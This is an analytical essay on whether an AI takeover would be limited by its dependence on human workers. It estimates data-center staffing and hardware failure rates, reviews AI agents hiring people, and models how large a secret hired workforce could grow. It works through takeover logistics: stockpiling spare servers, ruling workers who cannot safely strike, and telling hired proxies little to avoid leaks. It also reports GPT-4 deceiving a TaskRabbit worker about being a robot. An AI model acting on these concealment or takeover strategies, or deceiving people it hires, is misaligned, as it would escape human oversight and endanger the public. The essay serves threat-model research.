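Data centers employ few people for their cost. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that a typical one supports fewer than 200 local jobs, including technicians, facilities staff and security. Quartz (2026) reports that the developer of a very large site in Abilene, Texas, has promised at least 57 permanent jobs, and that data centers generally have operations staff in the low hundreds. eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth* cites *Wall Street Journal* figures of 1,500 people to build the Abilene site and about 100 to run it.

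Oracle (2026) claims that its AI data centers typically employ more than a thousand people each once they are operating. Oracle has a reason to give a high number, since communities often object that these projects bring few jobs, but a large campus that keeps expanding could employ more people than a typical site. Even a thousand people is a small workforce for a major industrial plant.

*Data center staff shortages don't need to be a crisis* (Ascierto, 2021) forecast that data centers worldwide would need nearly 2.3 million full-time staff by 2025, up from about 2 million in 2019. The forecast includes data centers that run no AI and predates the current building boom. CBS News' *Data center frenzy is spurring a jobs boomlet for blue-collar workers* reports that the United States has roughly 4,000 data centers, with another 3,000 planned or under construction. If each site employed 100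 people, all 7,000 would employ 700,000, close to the 697,000 permanent US jobs that an advocacy group founded by Meta projects.

These workers are hard to replace. According to TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies*, 53% of operators report difficulty filling jobs, and electrical skills are among the hardest to find. An AI that lost its technicians might have trouble hiring others even if the rest of society were working normally. But the shortage also gives operators a reason to automate the work.

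Chipmaking adds relatively few people to the total. Adding Carl Shulman's figure of 80,000 workers at TSMC and Nvidia to the number of data-center workers worldwide gives about 2.4 million. If Cotra's "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, more than 17 million of those people work elsewhere, such as at power companies, equipment makers, mines, chemical plants and shipping firms.

The number of workers AI depends on varies with how they are counted. Suppose a country's electricity system employs 400,000 people and AI uses 5% of its power. AI's proportional share is then 20,000 workers. But if all 400,000 stopped work, AI would lose its whole supply, and if 380,000 stopped, the remaining 20,000 probably couldn't run the grid as it is now. They might be able to run a few power stations connected directly to data centers. The proportional share measures how much labor AI uses today, while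 the staff needed for a reduced system like this measures how little it could run on. Cotra's question about how many people could die without affecting the AIs is closer to the second measure.

An AI could abandon most of the economy, including everything that people make for one another's enjoyment, so it might need far fewer workers than its current suppliers employ. But the workers it kept would need food, medicine and housing, which other people provide. Tens of millions of people is a reasonable guess for the total, but the published figures directly support only a small part of it.

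### Faults in a cluster of 100,000 chips

Hardware failures in large training runs measure the work inside a data center more precisely. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates from this that a GPU causes a failure about once every 50,000 hours, or roughly six years. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 48 failures a day, or one every half hour.

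Meta's later data give both higher and lower figures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 80 a day. It also reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, a common design, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day for 100,000 GPUs.

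Many faults need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such interruptions, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study with only 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73%. The rest needed a reset, a repair or a replacement. The table applies both percentages to each fault rate. The last column is for a case in which nobody repairs anything and every fault that a restart can't fix permanently disables a whole server.

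| Basis for the fault rate | Faults a day | Faults a restart doesn't fix | Servers still working after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers | 29 | 8 to 22 | 52% to 80% |
| One fault per 50,000 GPU-hours | 48 | 13 to 37 | 34% to 68% |
| One fault every 18 minutes | 80 | 22 to 62 | 16% to 53% |

The last column assumes exponential decay, because fewer servers remain to fail as others drop out. If *f* of the cluster's 12,500 servers fail per day at the start, the share left after a year is e^(−365*f*/12,500). With 37 initial failures a day, that is e^(−1.08), or 34%.

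The real losses could be much smaller. Software can do some resets without people, and a server with one broken GPU may still have seven working ones. If each of the 37 daily faults in the middle estimate disabled only one GPU, 87% of the GPUs would still work after a year. Some machines also fail repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from data errors to seven servers, so isolating a few bad machines can prevent many later faults.

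Figures from IBM suggest a similar range. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), the company reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI infrastructure, and many failures required repair by the vendor. If that means 2–5% of machines fail each month and nobody repairs them, 54–78% would be left after one year and 5–30% after five.

A staff of 100 could easily handle the same faults. If each fault that a restart can't fix takes a technician two hours (an illustrative figure), the table's 8 to 62 faults a day would occupy about 3 to 22 full-time technicians. An AI could take over much of the diagnosis, which sometimes took Meta's engineers several days, and leave the technicians to swap parts.

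Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, because a cluster needs few spares. In its example, a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers has 20 server failures an hour, and operators take a day to replace each one, so 480 spare servers are enough. This argument is sound for a company with repair staff and suppliers. Without them, the cluster would use up the 480 spares in a day, and at that rate about 175,000 servers would fail in a year, more than the cluster contains.

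### Running for a year and replacing everything

Keeping some existing machines running for a year is much easier than replacing them indefinitely. An AI that expected to lose its human workers could run only 10,000 of its 100,000 GPUs and leave the rest connected in their racks as replacements. At Epoch AI's fault rate, with ByteDance's share of restarts, it would lose fewer than four servers a day, and the unused servers would last about eight years. That estimate is too generous because it assumes that idle hardware doesn't deteriorate, but chip failures alone still would not stop an AI running at this scale for several years.

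Power and cooling would be a more urgent problem. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, presumably because people were maintaining the equipment. But pumps leak, filters clog and transformers fail. An AI could improve its chances by choosing a site beside a hydroelectric dam or a solar farm and stocking it with parts. It would still need a crew of people or robots able to do many kinds of repairs, but it wouldn't need a mining industry or a chip factory to keep the hardware running for a year.

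Solar panels, batteries, robots and chips all wear out, and a stock of spares only delays the need to make new ones. If Lee is right that restarting the semiconductor industry could take decades, an AI with eight years of chips would run out first. To avoid this, it would have to keep the existing factories running from the beginning, either by keeping their staff alive or by having robots that already do the staff's jobs.

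The objection is strongest against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone soon, using ordinary technology. It is much weaker against scenarios in which the AI waits until robots can replace human workers, as in *AI 2027*, or keeps survivors to work for it, as in Clymer's story. An AI that invented self-replicating biological machines might not need human labor at all, but that scenario relies on much more speculative claims about new technology.

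### Holding power while people keep working

The main reply to the skeptics is that an AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient to rule. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while depending on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on the people they governed. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it needed Dutch railway workers, and most of them kept working for more than four years. When they went on strike in September 1944, Germany brought in its own staff to run military trains, and the halt in food transport contributed to a famine among the Dutch.

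A strike against an AI could also hurt the strikers more than it hurt the AI. The grid that supplies data centers also supplies hospitals, water pumps and food warehouses, so the workers couldn't shut it down without endangering their own families. They might disconnect only the data centers, but the AI would presumably guard those connections. Most maintenance workers might not know there was anything to strike against, because repairing a transformer is the same job whoever is in charge.

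Workers can still bring down a government that depends on them. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of the country's oil exports and helped force the shah to leave in January 1979. An AI would face the same danger while it needed tens of millions of people, and a takeover has to last to count as one. The skeptics are right that dependence makes an AI's rule less secure. But that dependence would give people a chance to regain control only if they could agree to act together and endure the consequences.

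That chance would shrink as the AI used its power to reduce its dependence. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at all remote work, probably in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human physical labor to build robots, and she thinks that within a year or two they might control enough machines to make more chips and robots by themselves. Most of the evidence from robotics suggests it would take longer. If it took 20 years, the AI would have to keep people obedient or deceived throughout, which would be much harder, though some human dictatorships have lasted longer.

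Dependence on people is therefore a much stronger argument against early extinction than against takeover. RAND's requirement applies to an AI that wants to kill everyone, but one that wants to govern needs only that enough people keep working. Under current conditions, most people would probably do so for their ordinary wages.

### What would settle the matter

Cotra proposes mapping what people and machines each do at every stage of AI production, from mines to data centers, and how many of each it takes to sustain millions of AIs. A first step could be to find out how physically automated TSMC and the power industry already are. In her exchange with Lee, she says the result matters because needing a million people is very different from needing a thousand. If thousands or hundreds were enough, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain an AI.

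To test the skeptical argument properly, such a map would need to show headcounts, how long each stage could continue after its workers left, how long replacements would take to train, and which sites have no substitute. It should also separate the labor AI uses now from the minimum it would need to keep running, since the two could differ by a factor of ten or more.

Progress in robotics would provide another test. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is cost or knowledge. She would also track improvements in hands and the number of humanoid robots produced, and would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robot software stopped improving. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, their price and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid increase in cheap, reliable humanoids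 would suggest he was wrong even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

If factories automated rapidly with specialized machines but bought few humanoid robots, Cotra would see AI becoming less dependent on people, while Lee would see a sign that people would keep an essential role. Researchers could decide between these views by counting how many people those factories still needed on site, and for which tasks.

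A more direct experiment would be to lock everyone out of a working data center for a month, then for a year, and record what failed and whether robots could fix it. The same test would be riskier at a power station and very expensive at a chip factory. Even a successful test would leave out the suppliers, since a factory can run alone for a month on materials that people delivered the week before the test.

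## What people hired by AI agents have done so far

AI agents have begun to hire people, tell them what to do and pay them, mostly for small jobs and usually on behalf of a person or company.

The best-known early case is a 2023 test by METR, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved it. A researcher operated the browser for GPT-4, so the test showed that a model could deceive a contractor, but not that it could find, instruct and pay one unaided. Since then, agents have received credit cards and phone lines, and one company has built a marketplace for them.

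### Many workers and few jobs

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. People or AI agents post tasks and choose among the workers who apply, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves the result. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cited the platform's figure of more than 776,000 in July, and RentAHuman's home page has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Most workers therefore joined in the first two weeks, and growth since July has been under 2%. A profile also doesn't prove that someone wants work. The JURIST article, for example, is by a lawyer who signed up mostly out of curiosity.

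There were far fewer jobs than registered workers. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Many listings were for several people to do the same task, such as following a social media account, so together they offered 12,049 places, or about one for every 45 registered workers. The median advertised price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10. Nobody has published what customers actually paid.

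Mehta and Deshkumar say that 295 of the 303 listings (97.4%) were at least partly filled, but their table of listing statuses contradicts this.

| Status on 20 February 2026 | Listings |
|---|---|
| Open | 168 |
| Cancelled | 50 |
| Assigned | 39 |
| Completed | 37 |
| Partially filled | 9 |

Only 85 listings were assigned, completed or partially filled. The figure of 295 probably counts filled places rather than listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar attribute 194 of the 295 to nine listings. That would be 2.4% of the 12,049 places. Another of their tables gives an overall rate of 0.8%, or about 96 places, and they don't explain the difference. At either rate, more than 97% of the places were empty.

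A shortage of applicants doesn't explain the empty places. Mehta and Deshkumar report a total of 50,953 applications, but their breakdown by type of customer adds up to 29,953. If customers filled 295 places, they received roughly 100 to 170 applications for each one.

The "completed" status is also unreliable, since 35 of the 37 completed listings showed no filled place. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that customers were taking work without paying. To test this, one of them followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. One test can't show how common this is, and some customers may have closed tasks that nobody did. The number of jobs that people have finished and been paid for remains unknown.

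A larger count three months later found a similar market. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, 404 of which customers had already cancelled. YeckehZaare also searched two rival sites, which had one listing in total. Semafor, citing *WIRED*, reports a much higher figure of more than 11,000 job ads, but this may count places for workers instead of listings, as the site's own total apparently did in February.

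Individual workers have noticed the lack of demand. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, the *WIRED* reporter Reece Rogers offered his time for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then applied for tasks himself but had still earned nothing after two days.

### Who chooses the tasks

In the usual arrangement, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a user gives an agent a task and the agent passes it on to a hired person. The agent only arranges the hiring. An agent that chose the task itself would be acting more like the AIs in takeover scenarios.

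The listings rarely show which of these has happened. In February, 99 of the 303 came through channels meant for software. Customers posted 52 of them with API keys, which let a program use the site directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, so a program almost certainly submitted them. But a person could have written all 20 in advance, or told an agent exactly what to request. Agents can also use the ordinary website through a browser, and the count of 99 would miss those listings. It therefore doesn't show how many tasks an AI chose.

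The site also labels each customer as a human, an agent or something else. In *Hire a human*, an October article for El País, Pérez Colomé (2026) reported YeckehZaare's finding that 676 of the 779 listings in May, or 87%, were labeled "human". Another 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Users or the platform set these labels, and nobody outside the company can verify them. In February the label was nearly useless, because 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels.

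RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País that most listings come from people who run or use agents. This agrees with the labels but isn't independent evidence, because he said the company relies on users to identify themselves. His claim has some credibility because it is fairly modest for the founder of a marketplace for AI agents.

A few individual tasks are easier to classify.

| Task | Who chose it | What happened |
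|---|---|---|
| Holding a sign in Budapest that read "An AI hired me for this job" | A Hungarian artist who was trying out the site | Someone did it for two hours for $70 |
| Bringing beer to a convention | An agent helping to run the event, which had noticed that supplies were low | The agent paid someone to deliver it |
| Taking a cold drink to a man in Barcelona at an exact time | Unclear, though it came from an agent's account | Unknown |
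| Designing a body for a robot companion | Unclear, though the listing was written as if by an agent | 31 people applied |
| Walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes | Unknown | Someone did it for €9 |

The beer delivery that Semafor describes is the clearest example of an AI choosing a task. People had given the agent the general job of helping with the convention, and it noticed the shortage and decided to pay someone to fix it. A misaligned AI might hire people in the same way, because most of its errands would be steps toward some larger goal. Despite the wording of the Budapest sign, a person chose that task.

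YeckehZaare found that 75% of listings with an agent or bot label required physical action, compared with 45% of those labeled human. One would expect this if agents mainly hire people for what software can't do. But the 72 agent listings came from only 20 account names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, so a few customers could have produced the whole difference. YeckehZaare doesn't consider the difference confirmed.

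Some people are willing to apply for dubious work. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings that asked workers to open accounts, several of them in bulk, and one of these drew 87 applications. Another offered $150 for a verified account at a financial company and drew 35 applications. Applying is much easier than doing the work, and some applicants may not have understood what was wrong with it. Even so, it doesn't seem hard for a person or an AI to find someone to hire for a minor fraud.

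### Agents that manage a business

The workforces in takeover scenarios last for months or years, much longer than errands that take minutes or hours. The best evidence about longer jobs comes from Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the shop's agent, Luna, started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

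Andon Labs said the shop had human employees "because Luna knew that she needed them", in a blog post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. As with the beer, people set the goal and the agent decided that it required human labor, although anyone planning a shop would probably decide the same. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna also used Yelp to find painters for the building work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says that once the shop opened, Luna managed stock, prices and suppliers, while the human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves.

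The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026. Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that the café's agent, Mona, hired the baristas, obtained the permits, designed the menu and found suppliers. Brooks (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *The barista is human*, that the baristas make and serve the coffee. They also correct Mona's mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, and the baristas now display such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

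The café's mistakes were cheap and easy to see. At a chip factory or a power station, a wrong order could cost far more, and fewer workers would be able to recognize it. The café also depended on employees who wanted it to succeed, since a barista who disliked the arrangement could have accepted the eggs and kept quiet.

Neither business has shown that an AI can support its own workforce. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the café had taken in just over $5,700 by May, or less than $300 a day, and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. Luna predicted that the San Francisco shop would make a profit within three months, but the company's founders told KTVU this was unlikely. An earlier vending machine business, run by Anthropic's AI using a setup from Andon Labs, went bankrupt after journalists talked the AI into giving away its stock. An AI employer that is so easy to manipulate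 would struggle to control its money, let alone a large staff.

Most reports about the two businesses date from their first weeks, so they are much better evidence about hiring workers than about keeping them. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the shop's two workers, and Fortune reported in June that their pay was guaranteed. That probably makes the job more attractive than the same work for an AI with no company behind it, so we can't tell from the shop how many people would work for such an AI.

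Agents have also organized people without paying them. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, several agents planned an event in a San Francisco park in June 2025, and 23 people came. A volunteer hosted it because the agents could not be there. Sage had told the agents to hold an event, and curiosity about an event planned by AI was presumably a large part of its appeal. Such curiosity probably wouldn't keep people working in a factory for five years.

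### When people refuse

People can refuse an AI agent's request no matter how many messages it sends. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that an agent had pressed a software maintainer to agree to a request, and the maintainer refused. Maintainers decide which changes go into a program, so one refusal can be enough to block a request.

Rogers had a similar but less serious experience. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him. He wrote that the constant messages "gave me the ick". An AI can message someone repeatedly with almost no effort, but doing so can make people less willing to help and more likely to tell others about it, as Rogers did in a national magazine.

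These two cases can't show how often people refuse, but they suggest that a refusal matters more when the AI needs one particular person. On RentAHuman, a customer whose first choice declines an errand can turn to dozens of other applicants. An AI that needs the maintainer of a specific program, or the only technician who understands a certain machine, doesn't have other applicants to turn to.

### Whether instructions can replace skill

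Several takeover scenarios, including Clymer's and Kokotajlo's, assume that an AI could hire almost anyone and supply the necessary skill itself. The shop and the café don't test this assumption, because their staff already knew how to serve customers and make coffee or could learn in the usual way.

The most direct test is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 could use AI chatbots and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

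So few participants succeeded that the trial couldn't reliably distinguish between AI nearly doubling the success rate and cutting it sharply. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better. The trial is still strong evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into competent technicians, since about 95% of the people who used them failed to finish.

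The results for individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five, and the largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

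Small improvements on each task could compound over a long procedure. Suppose a job has three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each. The novice would finish the job 6.4% of the time. If AI raised each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 56%, the novice would finish 17.6% of the time, which is nearly three times as often, but would still usually fail. The trial did not find an increase like this, but it was too small to rule one out.

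An employer could try to make up for a low success rate by hiring more people. At 5.2%, about 19 novices would have to attempt the work for each one who finished it. That might be tolerable if failures did little harm and the employer could tell which results were good. It would work poorly at a power station, where one worker's mistake can undo what the others have done.

The trial is also out of date, because AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Its participants had to decide for themselves when to ask for help, without the constant coaching that Clymer and Kokotajlo imagine. But they had a working laboratory and the right supplies, which a secretive employer might not be able to provide. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, or a trial of continuous guidance by video.

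Business use hasn't filled this gap. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, mentions an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results. It also describes hiring people to record household chores as training data for robots. Robots that learn the chores from these recordings could eventually make the workers unnecessary, even if AI coaching never works very well. Forethought's tenfold gain from AI direction also hasn't been tested directly.

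### Low demand and the limits of hiring

Few places on RentAHuman were filled, mostly because customers wanted little work done. Finding out how many people AI agents could hire would require offering jobs at a given wage until suitable applicants ran out. The site was far from running out in February, when it had at least 100 applications for each filled place.

The number of profiles doesn't measure the limit on how many people would work for an AI either. Some people joined out of curiosity, as the JURIST author did, and the application count includes people more than once if they applied to several listings. Someone who would walk in circles for €9 might refuse to do it every day, or to do anything risky. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends repeating the early RentAHuman measurements on other platforms and at other times before drawing general conclusions.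 That advice applies to estimates of how many people are willing to work as much as to estimates of abuse.

Errands are probably a poor guide to larger workforces because they cost so much less. At the February median of $25 each, 10,000 errands would cost $250,000. Employing 10,000 people for five years, as in the earlier example, would cost about $2 billion in wages, assuming each person works 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour. An AI might conceivably pay for the errands through freelance work or fraud, but paying those wages would take the income of a substantial company, and so far an agent has struggled to keep one café going.

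An AI that needed a few harmless errands could therefore probably get them done today, as the agent at the convention did. Keeping a staff for years would be harder, though earning the money and managing competently seem to be at least as much of an obstacle as finding people who would accept an AI as their boss. No one has shown that an AI can guide untrained people through skilled production, and the one good trial suggests that the AI of 2025 could not. Better models could quickly change the last two judgments, since they might run a business at a profit and give clearer instructions.

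Agents' demand for human workers could also grow without any change in workers' attitudes. Most of RentAHuman's customers apparently still decide themselves what they want done. If companies let agents run more of their operations, those agents would need deliveries, inspections and repairs, and would have a budget to pay for them. Agents could then employ far more people than they do now, in open and legal jobs, before anyone had measured how many people would accept work from an agent.

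## How large a hidden hired workforce can grow

An AI that hires people for something the authorities would stop has to keep their shared purpose or employer secret, which limits how many it can hire. Someone who knows the secret can reveal it, or outsiders can notice a pattern of payments, purchases, arrests or odd tasks. A leak becomes more likely as more people learn the secret, and outsiders are more likely to notice a pattern as activity increases, even if nobody involved knows what the work is for.

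### When someone who knows the secret talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of the first risk. He wanted to test popular claims, such as that NASA faked the moon landings, by estimating how long so many people could have kept quiet. The model assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, *p*, of giving it away each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it.

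If *N* people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the probability that the secret has come out after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that insiders at American institutions had revealed. He assumed that each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated *p* from that.

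| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p*, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance program of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The next table applies the formula to a secret that must last five years. The last column uses a value of *p* 100 times higher.

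| People who know | *p* = 4.09 per million | *p* = 245 per million | *p* = 409 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% | 99% |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years before the chance of exposure passed 5%, compared with only 25 at the highest rate.

### Problems with the estimate

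The highest rate may be the most realistic. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, although he acknowledged that far fewer probably did. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, Grimes's method gives a rate (*p*) of 409 per million.

Other problems push the estimate the opposite way. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, so people may be better at keeping secrets than his cases suggest. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these three secrets were employees of the institutions involved who discovered what others were doing, not conspirators themselves. The risk of exposure therefore depends on how many people are in a position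 to find out, which is very hard to measure.

A single leak doesn't always stop a project. Researchers published the Tuskegee study in medical journals, and critics raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the study continued until 1972. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years before the scandal became public. Hagen adds that many plots need only temporary secrecy. An AI preparing to seize power could survive a leak if nobody acted on it in time.

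In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that a secret had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016). The error affected only groups whose size changes, so the tables above still follow from his model.

The corrected formula adds up the risk over time as the number of people who know the secret changes. In the earlier example of 10,000 secret recruits, turnover raises that number to 20,000 after five years. If former members are as likely to talk as current ones, the chance of exposure at the lowest rate rises from 18% to 26%.

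Grimes's formula has another flaw, which is that it uses a probability as the yearly leak rate. The rate can therefore never exceed one, and a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. If leaks are independent, the usual formula for the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). Using it makes almost no difference for 1,000 people at the lowest rate, but raises the chance of a leak among 100,000 people from 81% to 87%.

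The model is useful mainly for showing how quickly the risk grows as more people learn a secret. It can't predict how long any particular secret would last, because it is based on three dissimilar cases with very uncertain headcounts.

### Why hired strangers differ from loyal insiders

Robbins notes that two of the three cases come from law enforcement or security agencies, where secrecy is part of the job and breaking it can have serious consequences. These agencies vet their staff, who also have careers to protect and may believe in the work. A stranger hired online has few of these reasons to keep quiet. Someone who learned that the employer was an AI seeking power might also have strong moral reasons to report it.

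The value of *p* is therefore probably much higher for informed strangers, though nobody has measured it. If one in 100 talked each year, Grimes's formula would give a group of 20 a 60% chance of exposure within five years, and a group of 100 a 96% chance.

But most hired proxies wouldn't know the secret. Someone who delivers one parcel can't reveal a plan they have never heard of, and only people who know enough to expose the plan count toward *N*. An AI therefore has a strong reason to tell its workers very little.

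The law affects what these workers do if they become suspicious. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, English law treats a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime as an "innocent agent". In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the husband of murder. A hired proxy who really doesn't know about a crime has similar protection.

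A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty through willful ignorance. Courts can also convict a worker when they can't convict whoever gave the orders, so having an AI employer is no defense.

An innocent worker therefore has little to fear from answering police questions, and one who begins to suspect a crime has good reason to stop and report it early. A worker who has knowingly taken part in a crime has more reason to keep quiet. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for workers who ignore commonly known risks. This might make people warier of strange jobs, but it could also discourage them from reporting a job afterwards, because the report would amount to a confession.

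### When outsiders notice a pattern

Grimes deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders, but this may be the greater risk for an AI whose workers know almost nothing. Suppose one errand in 1,000 leads to a complaint to the police, and investigators see a connection once they have three complaints. The chance that they have at least three is 8% after 1,000 errands and 88% after 5,000.

This assumes that one group of investigators sees every complaint. If ten police forces each received a tenth of the complaints and never shared them, the chance of any one force having three would be about 13%. Real investigators might need more than three complaints, or might recognize a serious one immediately, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on sharing information.

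When an AI divides a job among more people, each of them knows less, so a damaging confession may be less likely. But it also creates more chances for something to go wrong, and more payments and messages, which may make a suspicious pattern easier to see.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how many people can work on something without knowing what it is. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). But people constantly left, and he estimates that about half a million had worked on the project by August 1945. Monthly turnover averaged 20% among construction workers at Hanford, Washington, and was 6.6% even among the people operating the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

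The earlier assumption that a fifth of workers leave each year looks optimistic compared with turnover at Oak Ridge. At Oak Ridge's rate, an organization with 10,000 jobs would have about 40,000 former workers after five years, rather than 10,000.

Most Manhattan Project workers would have had little to reveal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, employed a couple of thousand people at most, so only a small fraction of the project's workers understood its purpose.

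The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Investigators also cataloged 200 acts of sabotage and 100 cases of espionage from 1943 through 1945, according to FBI Studies (2014). If the project employed an average of 80,000 people over those three years (a rough guess), there was one leak per 160 person-years of work, about 1,500 times Grimes's lowest rate. Yet none of these leaks ended the project. Small disclosures are evidently common, so Grimes's *p* makes sense only as the chance of a disclosure that exposes the whole secret.

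Outsiders also noticed signs of the atomic bomb work. In March 1944, the reporter John Raper wrote an article for the *Cleveland Press* based on rumors in Santa Fe about scientists working nearby, according to an interview with Wellerstein on WQXR. Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that shortly before the bombs were used, many Washington politicians and journalists knew the army was working on an atomic weapon. Earlier, in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

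The Soviet Union also had spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that wartime security didn't catch any of them, despite reading mail and listening to telephone calls. The project kept its secret from most of the public and its own workers, but not from a determined foreign government.

Even this partial secrecy needed a powerful state. The government could take over land, vet applicants, ask newspapers to keep quiet and pay for everything from a concealed budget. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began asking about the spending in 1943, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and he did. The war also gave workers an acceptable reason not to ask questions. An AI hiring people secretly would have none of this help unless it already influenced a government.

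### Mexican cartels

Mexican drug cartels show that an illegal employer can grow very large without a government behind it. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that about 150 cartels had a combined 175,000 members in 2022 (range 160,000 to 185,000). The largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had about 18% of them, or 31,000 people.

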